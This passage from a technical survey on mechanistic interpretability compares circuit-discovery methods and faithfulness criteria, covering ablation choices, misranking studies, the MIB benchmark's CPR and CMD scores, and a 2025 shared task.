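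In the four larger models, they also copied the internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to switch between copying and recalling a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in both structure and behaviour.

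Mahale (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for IOI in GPT-2 small. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices, including the discovery objective, ablation, score and size threshold, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

These circuits also behaved differently. Two of them were both right or both wrong on only 60% of prompts. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and offers this as an answer to Makou and colleagues.

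The differences also affect what a researcher would report. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short description like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The most common description (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) to a few components, mainly in late layers. Descriptions differed for 27% of pairs of same-size circuits, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches did find some consistent structure.

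### Several small groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons in pretrained models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with the values they take when the question is who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba". Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

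Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons for up to eleven questions in each of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest subset that changed an answer had between one and eight neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

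These alternatives don't require backup paths, because the neurons' effects mostly added up and any subset with a large enough total effect could change the answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1. Any four neurons are enough, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 8 logits, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Similarly, Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

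This experiment doesn't test faithfulness, because it shows which neurons can change an answer rather than which can produce the right one. But similar arithmetic applies to circuits that researchers judge only by accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a model has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. If the difference between two subsets' outputs is small compared with the margin by which the model favors the right answer, both subsets give that answer. Their proof treats the network as locally linear and leaves out normalization.

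### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between Mahale's results and those of Makou and colleagues comes from which circuits they compared. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones. Circuits that do little better than guessing will rarely agree, but in the four larger Pythia models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues also used IOI and GPT-2 small and found two circuits with the same 4% overlap that agreed on every prompt, so the choice of task and model can't be the whole explanation.

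Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits were right on 88% to 96% of prompts, depending on the model. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that were each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts (0.88² + 0.12²), and two that were each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The observed agreement is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce.

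Mahale's most accurate circuits gave a similar result, with 92% agreement but a kappa still below 0.05. The circuits in both studies may get most prompts right and make different mistakes on the rest. Transferring edges and swapping internal states provide better evidence for a shared copying mechanism than the agreement figures do.

Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different variants of a task often fail to transfer in both directions, which also seems to conflict with the copying results. The choice of task explains much of this apparent conflict. Their sequence-completion task is close to copying, and its circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs, compared with only 3 of 21 pairs for IOI. Rai and colleagues also made larger changes to the prompts, such as adding a person or changing the syntax, while Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens the model had to copy.

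The two studies' standards for transfer also differ in strictness. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common tokens reached only 72% on rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' standard, some of those pairs might count as one-way transfer.

A single faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit was 92% faithful on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuits found on each task alone almost completely failed on the other task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of those circuits.

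The same thing may happen within IOI. When Chen, Jin and colleagues barred their search from using the three edges of their smallest circuit, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. When they split the prompts by name order, it found good circuits for each order. Resampling a mixed set of prompts could therefore change the circuit partly by changing the balance between mechanisms.

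### Completeness, stable cores and several valid answers

Completeness is the obvious way to choose between faithful circuits. In the OR example, the complete circuit is the union of the two paths, and searching in both directions can recover it. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches with different random seeds, either only corrupting clean runs or also restoring corrupted ones. With restoration added, two IOI circuits of 1,000 edges differed on average by about 22 fewer edges for ACDC, 5 fewer for EAP and 90 fewer for Edge Pruning. The edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role in the published IOI explanation, so some circuits that look different may contain different copies of the same step.

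The less compute-intensive test for completeness, which removes the circuit and checks that the model fails the task, doesn't always distinguish between equally faithful circuits. Both of Chen, Jin and colleagues' nearly separate IOI circuits passed it. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model could no longer do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit's remaining edges. Comparing the circuits with the model under many smaller knockouts might distinguish them.

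Including every alternative can also produce a circuit too large to be a useful explanation. In 20 searches for an IOI circuit, Chen, Jin and colleagues found circuits that averaged about 930 edges. The union of those circuits had 7,382 edges, nearly a quarter of all the edges in the model.

Another option is to keep only the edges that recur across repeated searches. For copying, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger Pythia models. Keeping only the edges that appeared in all five was too strict, and recovered just 14% of that accuracy in the largest model.

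On IOI, the 20 circuits shared only 11 edges. With those edges alone, the model picked the right name more than 90% of the time, but they included the three-edge circuit through head 10.7, so the ablation may explain this accuracy. In the OR example, the two paths share no internal nodes, and a majority vote would keep whichever path the search found more often.

Researchers can instead report a family of circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap and their errors vary. Mahale proposes listing every defensible combination of settings and reporting what share of them supports the most common conclusion. Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar edge scores and find a circuit for each group. Their method separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and gave clearly different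 circuits in four of them. For other pairs, it did not consistently outperform random grouping.

Researchers could also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that a circuit might likewise only need to predict the model's behaviour or help control it. Whether that is enough depends on the researcher's goal. In the OR example, either path is enough for someone who wants a small network that does the task, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to find both. If several explanations are acceptable, low overlap with an annotated circuit is not in itself an error, because the circuit that was found might be an equally good alternative.

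## Can faithfulness prefer the worse of two circuits?

A researcher with several candidate circuits for a task will usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this practice by comparing circuits of the same size for the same task. They found that the circuit with the higher score was often slightly worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts, and sometimes much worse.

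### Two scores for each circuit

The study covers four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym) and ten InterpBench models, which Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. Every circuit gets two scores.

The faithfulness score, $F$, is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts and negated so that higher is better. Geng and colleagues calculated it separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The second score, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts or, for Greater-Than, how often it gives a later year. They measured $Q$ with resampling, using three sets of replacement values per prompt, whichever ablation they used for $F$.

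Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better circuit, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The pair is misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

A researcher who trusts the faithfulness score loses $Q(B) - Q(W)$ percentage points. Matching the circuits for size rules out the explanation that one does worse because it contains less of the model.

### Circuits made by swapping edges

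To separate the score from the search, Geng and colleagues first compared circuits that no discovery method had produced. These were published or known circuits in which they had swapped anything from a single edge to three quarters of the edges for random outside ones. (For Acronym they swapped whole heads.)

With resampling, the score misranked between 4% and 8% of pairs of edited circuits on the published tasks. On Greater-Than, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs the circuit with the better score agreed less with the annotated circuit, by 25.5 points on average.

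Larger edits did not always cause more misrankings. Under mean ablation, the score ranked an edited version above the published IOI circuit in 2 of 30 comparisons after one swap, 25 of 30 after 48 swaps, and none after 482. With 48 of its 963 edges swapped, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.7% of answers on average, against 99.0% for the published version. The published circuit can favour the right name more strongly than the model does, and KL divergence penalizes that. A few random swaps may bring the circuit's confidence closer to the model's while causing some wrong answers.

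### Circuits from discovery methods

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (Subnetwork Probing applied to edges) 30 times on each task, and compared the circuits from each method with one another. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four published tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in those pairs.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
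| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

About 15% of all these pairs tied on agreement, so the score could not misrank them. Among the rest, pooled across the four methods, the score picked the worse circuit 21% of the time with resampling, 33% with mean ablation and 49%, about chance, with zero ablation.

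The median loss under resampling was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had losses of 5 points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each), so 0.67 points is a lead of two answers. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse that lead. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when computing these rates, so some of the misrankings are probably sampling noise.

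A high rate can also just mean that a method's circuits are equally good. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but its IOI and Greater-Than circuits averaged at least 98% on $Q$, so there was little difference between them. Edge-SP has the lowest rate, but choosing between its circuits by their score under zero ablation led to a large loss in quality. Much of that loss probably comes from Acronym, where two of its circuits differed by 66 points.

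The choice of ablation also affects how the published circuits compare with automated ones. On IOI, the resampling score ranked the published circuit and ACDC's incorrectly in none of 30 comparisons, while the mean-ablation score did so in all 30, with an average loss of about 4 points.

Replacing KL divergence with logit difference or probability difference barely changed the overall rate under resampling. All three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, and in 144 of those the loss was at least 5 points. However, the two alternatives score a circuit higher if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does, so their failures are weaker evidence about faithfulness as Hanna and colleagues define it.

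### Do the replaced signals cause the mistakes?

Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit keep computing during a faithfulness test, but the test replaces some of their inputs with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. For example, a Name Mover Head reads a residual stream that many heads outside the circuit have also written to. If the test changes what those heads wrote, the Name Mover may attend to a different word, even though its weights are the same. One circuit may tolerate such changes better than another, and this tolerance raises its score even if it is a worse account of how the model normally works.

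To test the explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment, half from the published tasks and half from InterpBench. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points on $Q$ (3.36 on average), and the score misranked them on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their original values in both circuits and recalculated $F$.

They grouped the signals by the node that receives them and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, starting with 80% of the groups. When a selection worked, they drew the next, smaller selections from it. A repair counted only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

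| Share of groups restored | Pairs corrected, out of 100 | Median number of connections restored |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 283 |
| 40% | 87 | 128 |
| 20% | 82 | 83.5 |
| 10% | 66 | 31 |
| 5% | 60 | 17 |

At least one selection worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 pairs that the score had misranked under resampling. Replacement values from real prompts can therefore also disturb a circuit.

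This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but weaker evidence that distortion is why the worse circuit won. Each pair got up to 50 attempts, and if each attempt independently had a 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{50}$). Repairs came faster than a 10% chance would predict, since 92 pairs needed ten attempts or fewer. But restoring every signal would turn both circuits into the full model, so with 80% of the groups restored, much of what the score measures is the model's own computation, and the repairs at 5% are more informative.

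Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls. A useful control would start with pairs that the score ranked correctly and count how often the same procedure makes the ranking wrong. If that happened nearly as often as the procedure corrects wrong rankings, the restorations would only be reshuffling circuits with similar scores.

### A disagreement between two measures of behaviour

The agreement score $Q$ also comes from an ablation, so if replaced signals distort the faithfulness score, they distort $Q$ as well. "Better" here therefore means better under resampling. Geng and colleagues didn't measure $Q$ again after restoring the signals, so we don't know whether the circuit they call better would still have agreed with the model more often.

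When $F$ uses zeros and $Q$ uses resampling, a misranked pair may show only that the two ablations give different results, which Miller and colleagues had already found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists an alternative to zeros, optimal ablation, which replaces each component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance.

When both scores use resampling, they can still differ for a legitimate reason. Suppose a model is nearly undecided between two names:

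| | Mary | John | KL divergence from the model | Same answer as the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55% | 45% | 0 | |
| Circuit A | 48% | 52% | 0.01 | No |
| Circuit B | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | Yes |

Circuit A scores better on KL divergence, and circuit B scores better on answer agreement. Someone who wants to know why the model is undecided would be right to choose A. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere does not.

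They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of problem, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, as one of four ways that interpretability research goes wrong. The title of Geng and colleagues' study is a question about mechanisms, but the reversals they count are between two measures of behaviour.

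The InterpBench comparisons come closest to showing that faithfulness scores can favor the wrong mechanism, because the right circuit is known. Geng and colleagues made 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited version of it. The known circuits agreed with their models on at least 97.3% of answers, so in any misranking with an agreement gap of 5 points or more, the known circuit must have been the better one. There were 364 misrankings that large with zero ablation and none with resampling. In one model, swapping three quarters of the circuit's edges cut average agreement from 99.9% to 10.8%, yet all 30 edited circuits had better zero-ablation scores than the known one. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the known circuit may have scored worse because it gave confident wrong answers when the rest of the model was zeroed.

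But that test is unfair to the known circuits because the components outside them are inert only under resampling. With resampling, large mistakes occurred between two edited circuits in only 1,138 of about 156,000 comparisons.

So the study gives a practical reason not to choose between circuits on a small difference in faithfulness, and a strong reason not to choose on a zero-ablation score when behaviour under resampling is what matters. It doesn't show how often a researcher who chooses circuits by their faithfulness scores ends up with the wrong mechanism.

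### Ablations that cancel out

A search that optimizes faithfulness can also exploit the fact that the test ablates everything outside the circuit together. Suppose four components contribute to a model's logit difference:

| Component | P | Q | R | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +5 | −5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 2 |

Ablating P and Q together leaves the logit difference at 2, so the circuit of R and S looks perfectly faithful. It also passes the opposite test, since removing R and S from the model leaves a logit difference of 0. But ablating P alone changes the logit difference to −3. P and Q have larger effects than anything in the circuit, but neither test detects them because their effects happen to cancel on these prompts. With thousands of components, there are many such combinations that a search could find.

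The concern came up in 2026 in discussion of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For that paper, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimizing a combination of task loss and node count, with the remaining nodes mean-ablated. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar quality. One, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

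This search optimizes for small circuits with low loss, so finding them is weak evidence that the model works that way. When another researcher replicated the method on models trained on short stories, the pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and it was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. In another task, many of the pruned circuits got nearly every prompt wrong when two characters had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those prompts. The pruning prompts had always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the gender opposite to the wrong character's.

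This replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original work. Its results may therefore exaggerate the problem in the original circuits.

Normalization creates another shortcut. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the model's last normalization step then scales up whatever remains, so a few components that barely affect the full model's answer can determine the pruned model's answer. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger.

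The OpenAI researchers also found that deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) argues for testing this separately, because faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. A misleading circuit can pass both tests, as the example with P and Q shows.

A better defence is to ablate many different subsets of the outside components. In the example, any subset with P but not Q would expose the problem. An adversary could also choose the subsets, but it should have to use the same one for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise, it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise. The OpenAI researchers write that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This stricter test swaps in activations from other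 prompts wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

They also have some evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Their circuit for closing nested lists measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake.

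### Circuits in networks with scrambled weights

The nonsense task requires a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues used a similar control in 2023, when they searched for an induction circuit in a network with shuffled weights. They added it because earlier research had found subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights. Their shuffling kept the activations at roughly their usual size.

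HISP and Subnetwork Probing partly succeeded on the shuffled network with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing also did so, to a lesser extent, with corrupted values. All three methods generally reached a lower loss with zeros than with corrupted values on both the intact and shuffled networks. Conmy and colleagues found this puzzling because zeros should be more destructive. They suggested that zeros may do more damage to components that work against the task.

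*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers run this kind of control routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. For circuits, the equivalent control is to run the same search on a randomized copy of the network and check whether the real network's result is clearly better. Researchers can also randomize a single block, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, to find out which part of the network or stage of training a result depends on.

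Testing a method on a randomized copy of a model can show that it finds circuits where there are none, but can't show which of two circuits from a working model is better. ACDC did not show the same tendency to fit the shuffled network, yet Geng and colleagues' score misranked a fifth of the pairs of ACDC circuits on the published tasks.

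## How the criterion changes the comparison of discovery methods

A discovery method returns a different circuit at every size, so anyone comparing methods has to decide which sizes to test, how to combine the results, and which score to use. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes these choices. Its results show how much the ranking of methods depends on the score.

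### A benchmark with two scores

MIB compares circuits on four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (with the answer stated in the prompt), and grade-school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, and GPT-2 small appears only for IOI, so the main results cover eleven combinations of model and task.

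Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, which is used as the corrupted prompt. For example, one IOI prompt mentions Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to". Its counterfactual changes that last "Nick" to "Bob". Everyone who tests a circuit on this prompt replaces the values outside the circuit with values from that counterfactual. Researchers develop their methods on public data and then submit circuits for scoring on a private test set, where the IOI prompts use new names and objects.

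The benchmark measures circuit size as a share of the model's edges. Including a whole head or MLP counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including half of its output dimensions counts as including half of those edges. This puts methods that select edges and methods that select nodes on the same scale.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, $f$, with the logit difference, on the usual scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. They point out that researchers have used this measure for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore has a score for each purpose. If $C_k$ is a method's circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, then

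$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. For CMD, the points are the distances of $f$ from 1.

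To see how the scores can conflict, suppose we test two methods at only three sizes:

| | $f$ at size 0 | $f$ at size 0.5 | $f$ at size 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method that overshoots | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Method that matches the model | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the method that overshoots, CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85. Its distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, so CMD is 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35. Overshooting at the middle size improves CPR by 0.1 and worsens CMD by the same amount.

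The two scores are also computed on different circuits. Most methods score every edge. Mueller and colleagues build the CPR circuits from the edges with the highest scores, which leaves out edges that hurt performance, and the CMD circuits from the edges with the largest absolute scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, direct patching of every edge has a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. The same circuits could not produce both figures, because circuits whose faithfulness averages 2.30 would have a CMD of at least 1.30.

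### Large circuits dominate both scores

Both integrals weight equal stretches of the size axis equally, and large circuits cover most of that axis. With the benchmark's ten sizes, the circuit with half of the model's edges gets 40% of the weight, and the full model gets another 25%. The five circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer get 3.4% in total.

This explains the scores of the random circuits that Mueller and colleagues included as a control. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which are the scores the random circuits got for IOI in GPT-2 small.

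It also means that a method can get a very good CMD even if its small circuits fail. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and below, and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be 0.03. EAP-IG has the same score on IOI in GPT-2 small, so we can't tell from the score whether its small circuits fail. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because a person can hope to study circuits of that size.

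### Which methods come out ahead

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average on both CPR and CMD. They also used the InterpBench procedure to train a small transformer to do IOI with a known circuit, and measured how well each method recovered the circuit's edges by the area under the ROC curve. In the table, CPR and CMD are averages of the published results over the eleven combinations.

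| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | ROC area on the constructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP with averages | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Node attribution | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
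| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The activation version of EAP-IG blends clean and corrupted activations at each layer separately instead of blending the two prompts at the input. Node attribution is the equivalent of EAP for single dimensions of a component's output. The information flow routes method runs no interventions and keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

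Some results hold in all three columns. Node attribution does worse than EAP with counterfactual values, integrated gradients improve node attribution, and the activation version of EAP-IG is near the top.

Other rankings change with the criterion. EAP-IG leads on both faithfulness scores but only ties with information flow routes at finding the right edges, even though information flow routes does little better than chance on CMD. Results on the constructed model may overstate how well information flow routes works. The model performs only IOI, so an edge that carries a strong signal probably belongs to the task. In a pretrained model, such an edge could serve many other purposes.

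Replacing counterfactual values with averages during the search makes EAP much worse on CPR and CMD, but slightly better at recovering edges. Mueller and colleagues expected the drop in faithfulness, because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual values and a search that uses them matches the test more closely. Some of the advantage of counterfactual values may therefore come from this match rather than from a better circuit.

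Direct patching has the most contradictory results. It scores best on both faithfulness measures for IOI in GPT-2 small, but its ROC area on the constructed model is 0.28, well below chance. It also does poorly on IOI in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49 against EAP-IG's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

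The ROC areas come from one model with six layers of four heads each, and random scores had an area of 0.44 when they should average 0.5, so a difference of a few hundredths means little. The columns also use different models, so a change in the methods' ranking between columns could come from the model rather than the criterion.

CPR and CMD can rank methods very differently on the same model and task. On the colour questions in Llama, node attribution with integrated gradients has the highest CPR, 1.87, but its CMD is worse than EAP's (0.33 against 0.09). On IOI in Qwen, EAP's CPR of 0.26 is slightly below that of random circuits, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than their 0.72. EAP apparently finds edges with large effects in Qwen but often gets the direction of those effects wrong, which reduces its CPR without affecting its CMD.

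### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for an open competition. Three teams submitted eight circuit-discovery methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team's hybrid entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but selected edges differently. It resampled the training prompts, discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples, and reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive effects. It also tried choosing all the edges together by integer programming, rather than one at a time. The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output.

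Which entry did best depends on the score. The hybrid had the highest CPR on all three task-model combinations it was tested on, including 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The edge-selection entry did especially well on CMD, with 0.01 on IOI in both Qwen and Llama. On the colour questions in Llama, however, it beat EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 to 1.05) but did much worse on CMD (0.45 to 0.14). The path-scoring entry had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen.

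Some of the apparent gains over earlier methods are doubtful. Arad and colleagues label all their results as private-test scores, but their figures for the earlier methods match the public-test scores that Mueller and colleagues published. On the private test, EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 1.73 in Qwen. The edge-selection entry was no better, at 1.89 and 1.71. After this correction, the edge-selection entry still leads on IOI in Llama (2.39 to 2.04), and the hybrid still leads in GPT-2 small.

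None of the entries has an edge-recovery score on the constructed model. The competition therefore shows that combining methods and filtering out unstable edges can raise faithfulness, but not whether these steps find more of the right edges.

### Does CMD penalize correct answers?

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM, a method that does very well on CPR. It addresses a weakness of gradients in attention. When a head divides its attention between two positions that hold similar information, reducing the score of one position moves attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. Both positions then get gradients near zero, even though the head depends on at least one of them. GIM computes the gradients as if the head's attention were more evenly spread, which makes these joint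 effects visible.

It also makes two smaller corrections. One holds the scaling in normalization layers fixed, so that the gradient excludes the growth of the remaining components when one shrinks. The other halves the gradient wherever two signals that depend on the same input are multiplied. For example, if an input of 3 feeds two factors, 4 × 3 and 5 × 3, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but an ordinary gradient estimate counts the effect through each factor in full and gives 360.

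GIM's average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods tie on CMD at 0.07. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's strength is distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which CMD doesn't capture because it uses absolute scores. They also call CMD flawed because a method that correctly gives a harmful component a large score will include it in the circuit, which lowers $f$ and worsens CMD.

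Whether that happens depends on the other components. Suppose several components add up to a logit difference of 2, and we add them to the circuit one at a time:

| Contributions | How the method ranks the −2 | $f$ as the circuit grows | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −2, +1 | By its true size | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.33 |
| +3, −2, +1 | Last | 1.5, 2, 1 | 0.50 |
| −2, +1, +1, +1, +1 | By its true size | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.00 |
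| −2, +1, +1, +1, +1 | Last | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 1 | 0.40 |

When three components contribute +3, −2 and +1, CMD gives a better score to the method that identifies the harmful component. Edin and colleagues say that this method scores worse when there are four helpful components of +1 each, because the harmful component enters the circuit before the components it works against. The penalty mainly affects small circuits, so it probably has little influence on scores that depend mostly on large ones.

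CPR doesn't solve this problem. A method gets a high CPR by leaving harmful components out of the circuit. An average of 2.13 means that GIM's circuits favour the right answer roughly twice as strongly as the models do. CPR is useful for finding what supports a behaviour, but an explanation of why GPT-2 small isn't more confident on IOI has to include the Negative Name Movers, and including them doesn't raise CPR.

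### Methods trained on the score

Edge Pruning and similar methods assign each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the edge's clean signal gets through. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the ablated model's predictions close to the original's, usually by minimizing KL divergence, while penalizing the number of edges kept. A faithfulness test with the same ablation therefore partly measures how well the training worked.

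MIB includes one method of this kind, uniform gradient sampling, which trains on KL divergence with counterfactual values. It ran only on GPT-2 small and Qwen because it needs too much memory for larger models. Training on something so close to the test did not give it an advantage:

| | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
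| CMD, EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| CPR, uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| CPR, EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |

On IOI, the method's CPR is much lower than EAP-IG's. This is not a failure, because the method is designed to find circuits that match the model, and circuits that matched it perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1.

A check on such a method is more informative the more it differs from the training objective. The benchmark's private test set has different prompts but the same ablation, so it can't be used to detect whether a circuit exploits the ablation. Measuring logit difference instead of KL divergence adds little, since a circuit that matches the model's whole output distribution also matches its logit differences.

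Zhang and colleagues use a stronger test, which checks whether a circuit repeats the model's mistakes. An Edge Pruning circuit with almost perfect faithfulness failed this test on IOI. Testing with a different ablation also helps, although a circuit may fail only because the new ablation measures something different.

We can directly test whether a method found the right edges only when the circuit is known, as in MIB's constructed model. Uniform gradient sampling had a ROC area of 0.74 on that model, which ranked in the middle of the methods compared. For a pretrained model, the closest substitute is to use the circuit to predict something new about the intact model, then run that model without any ablation to check the prediction.

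### Studies that use several criteria

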